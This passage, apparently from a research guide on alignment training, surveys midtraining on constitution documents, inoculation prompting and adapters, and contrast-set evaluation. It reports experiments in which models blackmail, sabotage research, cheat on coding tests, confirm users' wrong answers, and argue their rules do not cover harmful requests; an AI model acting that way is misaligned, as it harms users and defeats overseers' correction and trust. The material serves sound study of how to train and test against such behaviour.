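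Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found little benefit from giving a model reasons for its rules. They used documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train three versions of gpt-oss-20b, each on a different constitution. All three constitutions contained the same five rules. One gave no reason to follow them, one said to follow them because the constitution assigned them, and one derived four of them from the fifth, which was to be pro-American. The three models scored about the same on tests of misalignment and honesty. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. All three learned to comply, and they were about equally likely to argue first that their rules didn't cover the request.

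The studies used different models and training, and Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution. Their reasons were also unusual. In the third constitution, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. This gives the model a motive to obey the rule but little help in deciding what counts as harm. Explanations of why each rule exists can help with that decision, which may be why they worked better for Li and colleagues. No experiment has compared the two kinds of reason directly, but an author loses nothing by choosing reasons that help settle new cases.

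### Stories about well-behaved AI

Anthropic uses document training on Claude, with Claude's constitution as the specification. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining, including from science fiction in which AI systems turn against people. In one scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude.

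The researchers first tried to change these expectations with fiction alone. They gave a pretrained model the constitution and had it write stories about AI systems that live up to it. The stories did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on a general set of conversations, significantly lowered misalignment. Training on a large collection of constitution documents that emphasized positive stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When the researchers compared different amounts of text, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens.

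Some of the stories narrate an AI character's thoughts as it sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism or stays calm in a hard conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these, or 30 million tokens, reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

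Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effect lasts. They took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had learned from the constitution documents, and trained each one with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that began with better behavior stayed ahead throughout. But this later training rewarded the kind of conduct that the documents describe, so the result can't show whether the effect would survive training on something unrelated.

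### Google DeepMind's attempt with Gemini

Google DeepMind had more trouble with the method. Its team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini with certain good traits, then on conversations that demonstrate those traits. The team used four far tests:

- playing a therapist whose client wants a delusion confirmed
- working as an agent under pressure to break a constraint
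- the agentic misalignment scenarios
- talking for five turns with an auditor that adapts its pressure to the replies

The demonstrations improved the results on all four. The documents improved most of them, often on top of the gain from demonstrations.

For many weeks, though, midtraining produced no positive results and often severely damaged the model's general abilities. The damage also made the tests hard to interpret, because a model that can no longer use tools can look like one that refuses to misuse them. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant seemed to help, since midtraining had no chat skills to erase. This isn't strictly necessary, because Li and colleagues used instruction-trained models in their agentic experiment.

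The team made several other changes before the method worked. It first based the documents on a short list of traits, which led to stories that forced a trait into a situation where it didn't fit. The team got better results from a fuller description that also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. Before writing each training document, the team also decided which trait it would show, what Gemini would do, and how the text would convey the reason. The team didn't test these changes separately, so nobody knows which were necessary. The final models mostly kept their general abilities.

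### Reciting a principle without acting on it

Training on documents can teach a model to describe a principle without teaching it to follow that principle. Google DeepMind measured recall with questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored each value in the answer by how well it matched the intended traits. The documents improved these scores much more than the demonstrations did. But early models that could name the traits didn't reliably show them in conversation.

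Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between recall and behavior. The models that recalled the constitution best also tended to give better open-ended answers and to blackmail less. But the models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model may therefore learn part of a constitution as information about someone else.

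The main experiment of *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found a complete split between what the models recited and what they did. The model plays a clerk in an invented world who assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter for sharing out the work fairly, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 demonstrations in which both rules picked the same crew, and tested them on voyages where the rules disagreed. In a second version, 2% of the demonstrations favored the rule the documents had not taught. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, followed the rule from its documents.

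| Rule in the documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favor the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Choose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

The middle column repeats the cheese result in a much larger model. The last column shows that 164 contrary demonstrations could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents. After those demonstrations, the model usually ignored the charter, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

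The earlier calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose documents have raised the probability of the restaurant principle to 80%, with the rest divided among the three rival readings in the original proportions. One mistaken demonstration, in which the model responds to "How many days are there in June?" with a question, would lower that probability to about 19%, and no number of ambiguous bookings would raise it again.

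The documents gave more protection in the agentic experiment. When 2% of the demonstrations showed the opposite of the intended behavior, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a copy that had not learned from the documents. When 20% did, the rate was 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

Documents were also a weak substitute for missing demonstrations. The charter has seven rules for choosing a crew. When the demonstrations followed the charter but only five of its rules affected the choices, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of the relevant tests, compared with 19% without the charter documents. Gemma 3 27B followed them in 37% of the tests with the documents and 26% without. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without working through any cases.

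In another test, the documents described an invented version of Python. Demonstrating four of its rules made the models less likely to follow four others. GLM-4.5-Air's use of the undemonstrated rules fell from about 75% to 50%, perhaps because it learned from the demonstrations to write code without those rules.

The effect of the documents also depended on the type of later training. In a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on ambiguous demonstrations, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task without reasoning. When the model reasoned before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew.

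### How far OpenAI's results conflict

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports mostly negative results. The researchers trained one version of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AI systems choose an aligned action. They trained a second version on the same number of documents in which the systems choose a misaligned action, and a third version skipped this stage. All three then had reasoning training in mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

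On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on textbook questions, which resembled the documents less. On five of seven chat tests, the versions with aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly. The version with aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario, and the one with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the version with no documents, so the topic of the documents may have mattered more than the conduct they described. On tests of the model as an agent, such as impossible coding problems that tempt it to cheat, average scores did not differ significantly.

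Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers tested. OpenAI's documents did not explain a specification and were not followed by demonstrations. Li and colleagues found that documents alone achieved far less than documents with demonstrations, so we would expect a weak effect here. OpenAI lists documents about a specification among the kinds still to try.

The remaining disagreement is over whether stories improve agents' behavior. Anthropic's first experiment also used only fiction and general conversations, yet 14 million tokens of stories reduced misconduct by agents. In OpenAI's study, 340 million tokens made no measurable difference to agents. In the blackmail scenario, however, aligned stories helped in both studies.

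The training that followed most likely explains the rest. Anthropic's models had only a small amount of chat training after the stories, while OpenAI's had extensive reasoning training unrelated to values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) observed this kind of loss directly in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, where the advantage from their documents disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. Anthropic's finding that the effect survives reinforcement learning is compatible with this explanation, because that training rewarded harmlessness.

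Later training that is unrelated to a model's principles, or even opposed to them, doesn't always erase them completely. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for cheating on coding tasks, and the models learned to cheat. On written tasks unlike that training, the models still cheated about half as often as the original model. They had learned their constitution through demonstrations and reinforcement learning as well as documents, which may have made its effects last longer.

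Some of the variation may also come from technical details. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young et al., 2026) describes a method that uses documents to limit what models learn from later harmful examples. The method worked in a model with 120 billion parameters but not reliably in related models with 30 billion and 550 billion.

To test this directly, researchers could train OpenAI's model on documents that explain a specification, fine-tune only one of two copies on demonstrations, and then give both the same reasoning training. If only the copy with demonstrations behaved better as an agent, the missing demonstrations would explain the negative result. If neither copy did, the reasoning training would be the more likely cause.

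### Documents for the restaurant principle

These experiments suggest that documents work better as a support for good demonstrations than as a replacement for them. For the restaurant principle, the documents should explain cases in which the model asks a question, looks up the missing fact, or makes a safe assumption. The demonstrations should then show all three. If the demonstrations show only questions, the model may become less likely to check the calendar, even though the documents describe it doing so.

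The developer should also check the demonstrations for mistakes before paying for the documents. If 2% of 10,000 demonstrations contained a needless question, a reviewer who only sampled the data could overlook all 200. To find out whether the documents helped, the developer can fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same demonstrations but without the documents. The developer needs to test both copies again after any later training, using requests to book tables and delete folders as well as questions about the principle.

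## Naming an unwanted feature in the training prompt

Sometimes an author knows that every demonstration has the same fault but can't easily remove it. Suppose a restaurant has 5,000 chat transcripts, and in all of them the receptionist asks for a missing party size and also recommends the special of the day. The author wants a model to learn to ask for the party size but not to recommend the special. Deleting the faulty transcripts would leave nothing to train on, and the restaurant has no clean ones to balance them with.

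Inoculation prompting keeps the responses and changes the training prompts. The author adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted feature, such as "Recommend the special of the day in every reply". The author then fine-tunes the model and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published the idea in October 2025, in separate papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

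### Why asking for a fault can keep a model from learning it

Fine-tuning changes a model most where the model gave the demonstrated response a low probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the untrained model would recommend the special in 1% of its replies without the instruction and in 95% with it. The recommendation adds −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 to the loss without the instruction, but only −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 with it. Because the model already recommends the special when given the instruction, training does little to make the recommendation a general habit. The instruction doesn't mention party sizes, so the model still has to learn to ask for them.

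Tan and colleagues proposed this mechanism and tested it with an instruction whose meaning they had invented. They first taught a small Qwen model to speak German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish when told it was Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model had not learned to associate Alice with German, and after fine-tuning it spoke German as Bob too. A similar test with capital letters showed a weaker effect.

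### Spanish in capital letters

The clearest demonstration uses short mathematics problems with answers in Spanish, written in capital letters. An author might want a model to learn only one of these features. Tan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same answers with different instructions, then tested them with a system prompt that asked only for concise answers.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
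|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The copy with the neutral instruction learned both habits. The other two mostly learned only the habit their instruction left out, although no training answer had shown that habit alone. But the separation depends on the test prompt. When the prompt was a plain "You are a helpful assistant", the share of answers in English and in capitals fell from 75% to 35%. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, which the researchers could not explain.

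They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, the spread of a narrow bad behavior to unrelated topics. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this spread on three datasets, including one of insecure code. The models still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the instruction mentioned malice but not the coding fault. An instruction that described coding without mentioning a fault did not reduce the spread, and "You are evil" worked noticeably less well than versions containing the word "malicious".

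### Choosing the instruction

Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of fault. For each, they measured how strongly various instructions brought out the fault before training, and how well the same instructions kept the model from learning it when used in training. The last column gives the correlation between the two measurements.

| Model | Fault in the training data | What the instruction said | Correlation |
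|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Code that passes only the test shown | Write code that works only on that test | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always have high scores | Reviews that mention ambiance score higher | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B | The assistant always confirms the user's answer, which is always right | Behave as if the user's answer is correct | 0.57 |
| Qwen2-7B | Persuasive but abusive replies to Reddit posts | Write a mean and disrespectful reply | 0.69 |

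Instructions that brought out more of the fault before training generally gave better protection. An author can therefore compare many instructions with little compute and then train only once. On the restaurant reviews, the model lost accuracy without an instruction when the link between ambiance and scores was reversed, and the best instruction recovered most of that loss.

The researchers explain the pattern with a simple model. Let *T*₀ be how often the untrained model shows a trait under an ordinary prompt, *T*ₛ how often it does so under the instruction, and *T*\* how often the training data show it. After training with the instruction, the model's rate under an ordinary prompt changes by

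*k*(*T*\* − *T*ₛ),

where *k* is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. In 32 measurements, *k* was usually close to 1. Suppose that all the transcripts recommend the special and *k* is 1. An instruction that already produces the recommendation 80% of the time would let the habit grow by 20 percentage points, and one that produces it 95% of the time, by 5.

If the instruction makes the model show more of the fault than the training data contain, training reduces the fault. A member of the project, commenting on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, now thinks this is the more likely reason the method keeps training from strengthening the fault.

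The same formula applies to wanted traits, so the instruction should bring out as little of them as possible. When the training answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity meant the model learned nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When they were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. For the same reason, an author in the restaurant example shouldn't try to prevent needless questions by adding "Ask a question in every reply". The instruction would account for the useful questions too, and the model might learn to ask none.

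Small changes in wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the Gemma model's tendency to confirm wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement. The selection test also fails when a model doesn't follow instructions. No instruction made the Qwen2 base model cheat on coding problems before training, so the test could not rank the instructions, although some worked well.

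Mallen, one of the paper's coauthors, points out that fine-tuning works best with quite specific instructions, which require the author to already know the fault. A scan of the data can find some faults but may miss others.

### When the trait comes back

The main objection is that the model may still have the trait and show it when a prompt resembles the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment when the behavior is broadly harmful. They found it after training models on ordinary data mixed with poisoned recipes or insecure code, and also after inoculation prompting.

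In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as the 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine almost never gave that name without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the instruction present. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the name back in many cases.

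The results varied a lot between copies, and a different instruction suppressed the persona in every copy unless the test prompt closely resembled that instruction. Still, an author can't count on a model to respond only to the meaning of the training instruction. Similarly, when O'Brien and colleagues used an invented marker instead of an ordinary instruction, prompts that negated the marker or replaced it with a synonym often still brought back the bad behavior.

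How the training answers are written affects how much misaligned behavior returns. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. Qwen3-32B wrote all the answers. The table shows how often the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the prompt repeated that instruction word for word.

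| Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Written with reasoning, which the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| Written with reasoning, which the researchers kept | 3.1% |

The reasoning may work as a longer version of the instruction, since it includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer. But it can't explain the whole drop, because most of the drop remained when the researchers removed the reasoning. Training a model on its own answers can also help. With the instruction repeated, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B.

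Reinforcement learning typically meets both conditions, since the model learns from its own responses and often reasons before giving them. That may be why, as Dubiński and colleagues note, Anthropic found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its reinforcement learning. Anthropic's tests did not repeat the training instruction, though, so they measured something different from what the table above reports.

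A simpler effect also explains some of the apparent protection. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke show that even an arbitrary fixed training prompt can make a model display what it learned only when that prompt is present, so wanted traits also weaken without it. Varying the instruction's wording across training examples brings back more of the wanted trait, but also more of the unwanted one.

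The meaning of the instruction still matters. According to *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, instructions that asked for the trait worked better than placebo prompts, and a strong instruction lowered emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%.

### Replacing the instruction with an adapter

If a written instruction can become a trigger, a developer can try to supply the unwanted trait without words. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, do this with LoRA's small added matrices, called adapters:

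1. They train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. These can come from a different source than the main data.
2. They attach that adapter, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on the main data, which show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. They discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

The first adapter has the same role as the instruction. It already produces the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. Using a first adapter with random weights gave almost no protection.

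The method also works when no instruction can bring out the trait. In one test, the researchers wanted a model to learn French, but not a cipher, from French answers written in that cipher. The model could not produce the cipher on request, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher, while the adapters largely succeeded. The adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model for which inoculation prompting was ineffective because the model refused to produce hate speech when instructed.

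In three setups, the researchers looked for new triggers using negated, similar and related prompts. They found many with inoculation prompting but none with the basic adapter. An automated search for harmful responses also found no new triggers for the adapter, though the researchers consider this weak evidence.

However, the model learned less of the wanted trait than with inoculation prompting. Two variants used adjustable gates to control how strongly the first adapter acts. They preserved more of the trait but brought back some triggers, which were weaker than those from inoculation prompting. Averaged over nine setups, the adapters offered the best observed trade-offs, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

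*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) later reported a less favorable comparison. Three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters were trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports that also included historical background, the wanted trait. The adapter made the written instruction a weaker trigger in two of the models, but the historical background disappeared.

Their own method uses a new token as the instruction. They first train the token to represent the unwanted trait, then remove it before deployment so that users can't type it. In one of the three models, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% after inoculation prompting with the English instruction. But the method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and an automated search for trigger prompts brought part of the trait back in the other two models.

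### When to rewrite the examples instead

Rewriting the examples is better when it can remove the fault and keep the lesson. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues compared rewriting with inoculation in six setups in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). In one setup, the example answers were in French and in capital letters, but only the French was wanted. They also tested a compromise for cases where few clean examples are available. They left the unwanted trait out of 5% of the examples, repeated those clean examples until they made up 25% of the training data, and gave them varied prompts that did not ask for the trait. The other examples kept the inoculation instruction.

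The compromise suppressed the unwanted trait better than giving every example the instruction, and preserved more of the wanted one. But across all prompts that did not request the unwanted trait, a model trained entirely on clean examples showed it least. The compromise also depends on catching the faulty examples. Leaving some among the supposedly clean ones made the unwanted trait much more common, while giving clean examples the instruction by mistake did little harm. An author who is unsure whether an example is clean should therefore give it the instruction.

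In the restaurant example, 5% would mean 250 transcripts with the recommendation removed. A language model that can delete one sentence from 250 transcripts can do the same for all 5,000, so this author should rewrite the whole set and check a sample. Inoculation prompting makes more sense when the fault affects the whole response, as in code written to pass a single test, or when having another model rewrite the responses would damage the skill being taught. It also suits reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new responses that nobody could rewrite in time.

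Some faults require new examples because suppressing a bad response doesn't teach the model a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim. Such models need demonstrations that reject the claim and give the right answer. If none of the restaurant's transcripts shows a receptionist accepting a complete booking without asking a question, the author has to write some that do.

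## Testing whether the model learned the principle or the surface

To find out what a model has learned, an author can take a request whose right response is known and edit it in two ways. A surface edit changes an incidental feature and should leave the response unchanged. A principle edit changes the feature that the intended principle depends on, so the response should change too. Suppose again that the restaurant needs only a day and a party size:

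| Version | Request | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | "Book me a table for Friday." | ask for the party size |
| Surface edit | "Book me a table for Friday. I've been a customer for 12 years." | ask for the party size |
| Principle edit | "Book me a table for Friday. There will be 12 of us." | book the table |

Surface edits and edits that change the right response are each misleading when used alone. A model that always asks a question passes every test that edits only the surface of an incomplete request, because a question is right both before and after the edit. Consistency training has the same weakness. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 moral cases with morally irrelevant changes. The changes often altered how many moral considerations a model listed, but their content stayed stable. Such tests are better at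 detecting failures than at certifying success, according to the paper.

Principle edits alone can also be misleading. A model that asks whenever a request contains no number gets both the base case and the principle edit right. It fails only on the request that mentions a customer of 12 years, because the "12" stops it from asking.

For this reason, some benchmarks for clarifying questions score how models handle both vague and clear tasks. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports how often a model asks about vague tasks and how often it answers clear ones directly. *CLEAT* (2026) found that models trained with different methods could ask about vague instructions at similar rates but differ substantially in how well they judged when a question was needed.

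### One hundred requests, three versions each

An invented example shows how to score the two edits together. An author writes 100 incomplete requests and makes one edit of each kind for every request. The surface edit adds an irrelevant number, and the principle edit supplies the missing fact, which also contains a number. The table shows how many of the 100 responses are right.

| Rule the model mostly follows | Base case | Surface edit | Principle edit | All three right |
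|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask if a needed fact is missing | 90 | 87 | 85 | 76 |
| Ask if the request has no number | 90 | 14 | 88 | 9 |
| Always ask | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models have the same accuracy on the base cases, so an ordinary test would rate them as equal. The model that always asks would even come out ahead. Averaging the three columns doesn't solve the problem, because that model would still score 67%. The joint score in the last column is

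*J* = (1/*n*) Σ *bᵢsᵢpᵢ*,

where *n* is the number of base cases, and *bᵢ*, *sᵢ* and *pᵢ* are each 1 if the model got that version of case *i* right and 0 if it didn't. One mistake makes the whole product zero.

With 100 cases, chance still matters. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*J*(1 − *J*) / *n*),

which is about 8 percentage points for a score of 76%. The gap between 76% and 9% is far too large to be chance. But if a third candidate scored 70%, the author could not conclude that it was worse than the first, because the margin for the difference between two such scores is about 12 points. Comparing the two models case by case would usually narrow that margin. Halving it by adding cases would take 400 of them.

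The base cases here all lack a fact, so the model that always asks scores well in the first column. In a better set, about half of the base cases would be complete requests, and the principle edit would remove a fact from them. The model that always asks would then get only about half of the base cases right.

### Writing and running the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write at least one surface edit for each rival reading on the author's list.
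2. Change one feature at a time, and record which one.
3. Have people decide on the right response without seeing the author's answer.
4. Send each version several times, always in a new conversation.
5. Keep the cases out of the prompt and the training data.

The rival readings come first because an edit is useful only if a plausible wrong rule would fail it. Si and colleagues built their test cases the same way, from texts on which two rules gave different labels. For the reading "ask if it concerns a booking", the edit could replace the table with a bouquet for delivery on Friday and leave out the address. A different fact is now missing, so the model should still ask a question, although a different one.

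Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend writing the edits without looking at a model's answers, because otherwise the edits tend to target that model's quirks. They also recommend labeling each edit by the feature it changes, so that evaluators can sort the errors afterward. On one dataset about the order of events, the labels showed that a model was correct on 66.5% of the edits that changed the order of mention, but on 60.0% of those that changed words such as "before".

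People need to check the answers because an edit can have consequences its author didn't notice. For example, "Book our usual table for Friday" might imply the usual party size. For its mathematics test, *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) discarded every pair where the edit made the problem ambiguous. Models can help find errors too. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 medical questions. One referred to a figure missing from the dataset, and another had a garbled correct option. A person should check the answer key when models agree on an answer that differs from it.

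Repeated samples catch a model that guesses only occasionally. They can also help show whether a model failed because it didn't ask for missing information or because it couldn't do the task. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares each attempt at an underspecified task with three attempts by the same model at the fully specified version. If a restaurant model can't complete a booking even with all the facts, its failure on the incomplete request is weak evidence of when it asks questions.

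### From contrast sets to altered mathematics problems

Both kinds of edit predate today's chat models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted them from software engineering, where testers change a program's input and check whether the output changes as it should. Their invariance tests use surface edits, and their directional tests use changes that should move the output a certain way. Google's commercial sentiment analysis tool failed 20.8% of the tests that replaced one place name with another. When the researchers added an insult such as "You are lame" to tweets directed at airlines, the tool rated 34.6% of them as noticeably more positive.

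Gardner and colleagues focused on principle edits. Experts made small changes to examples from ten existing datasets, usually changing the right answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and the model passes only if it gets all of them right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the datasets.

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Whole set right |
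|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Whether a sentence describes two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

People scored 94.3% on a sample of the original film reviews and 93.9% on edited versions, so the edits had not made the reviews harder for them. The model had therefore relied partly on patterns that happened to work in the original data. Making the edits was also practical, since for most of the datasets an expert needed one to three minutes per edit, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits.

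Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) later applied the idea to mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 school problems into templates and automatically filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. The solution steps stayed the same, but the accuracy of one model, Gemma2-9B, differed by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst sets. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

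Newer models can mostly handle the simplest of these edits. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, ran 1,000 of the altered problems on Claude Haiku 4.5, and its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points when it reasoned in words. But a model that does well on one kind of surface edit may do badly on another. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the structure of competition problems in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, although all the models did fairly well when only the wording changed.

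A model can also pass such tests by applying a familiar method to every problem that looks familiar. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with two edited versions of each of 279 difficult problems. The simple edit kept the solution method, and the hard edit changed the wording as little as possible while making that method fail. o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the simple versions and 78.5% of the hard ones. GPT-4o solved 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%, respectively.

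In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. The three must then sit in consecutive seats with the second presenter in the middle. This is true of a third of the consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

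Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt could make this worse. Models sometimes missed the small difference and copied a method that no longer applied, so a correct example led them to the wrong answer. An author testing a prompt should therefore include principle edits of its demonstrations, since copying is most likely there.

The same study shows why test cases must stay out of training. MetaMath-13B, a model trained for mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from a public training set, but only 5.2% of those from the matching test set. After simple edits to the training-set problems, its score on them fell to 7.3%. It had apparently memorized many of the solutions.

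### Humanity's First Exam

The most prominent recent test of consistency is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November 2026. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026). One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

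The researchers tested 18 models. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and found at least one right answer in every family. When they had to be right across repeated tries and the related questions, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between being right at least once and being right consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

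Part of that drop would occur even if every variation were equally hard for the model. A model that made independent errors on 3% of its tries would get four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A low joint score therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on surface features. Showing that requires errors that cluster on particular edits, as they did for the model that asked whenever a request had no number.

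The scores also exaggerate how often models fail at simple questions in general, because each original question was included only if at least one of five models answered it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A restaurant assistant that only reads messages would avoid most of this weakness.

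Two details of the design are worth copying. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 432 of the questions remain private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. The researchers also calculated the margin of error by resampling whole families of variations instead of single questions. A model tends to get the four variations of a question all right or all wrong, so they provide less evidence than four unrelated questions. An author who makes 100 restaurant cases from ten templates should likewise resample the templates.

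### Far tests and longer conversations

Small edits stay close to the cases the author thought of. A model could pass every edited version of a booking example and still delete the wrong project folders, because nothing in the test involved files, tools or irreversible actions. A far test checks for this by using situations unlike the original examples. Without one, Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect record on blackmail scenarios would have been misleading.

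However, a far test gives less information about why the model fails. If the model guesses which folders are old, the reason could be the tools, the subject, the length of the task or a general failure to apply the principle. Google DeepMind's team trained its model on single requests for difficult advice and chose far tests that each differed from this data in at least one known way, such as giving the model tools or continuing for several turns.

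An author can also add the differences one at a time. For the restaurant principle, the first test could be an ordinary booking with a calendar available to the model. The second could keep the calendar but ask the model to move a meeting without giving a new time. The third could ask it to delete old files. If the model passes the first two and fails the third, the problem is probably the new task rather than the use of tools. Principle edits of the far cases also help. For instance, adding a list of finished projects to the computer would reveal a model that avoids all deletion.

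Some failures appear only after several turns. Google DeepMind's team points out that a model can't change its mind under pressure in a one-message conversation. In the team's five-turn test, the auditor (another language model) considered before each message whether to increase the pressure, reduce it or try something else. The team found this useful for improving its training method because the auditor didn't repeat a fixed attack that the model could learn to resist.

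In the restaurant example, the model might ask for the party size and the user might reply, "Stop asking me things and just book it." The restaurant still can't hold the table without a party size, so the model should briefly explain why it needs the number. If it assumes a party of two instead, it abandons the principle to please the user. Suppose the user then says, "Fine, four people," followed by, "Actually, make it Saturday." The model should change the day without asking for the number again. Like the original request, the last message omits the party size, but the user has already given it.

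### Predicting side effects before training

These tests all require a trained model. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (October 2026) tried to predict, before any training, how training on one value would affect others. They studied 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. To measure the actual effects, they trained copies of four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time for 49 of the values, using two training methods.

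They then tested each copy on scenarios where two values call for different actions. Let *a* be how well the model's actions fit a value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a*′ the same score afterward. The effect on that value is

- (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rose or stayed the same,
- (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it fell.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5, because it closes half of the remaining gap.

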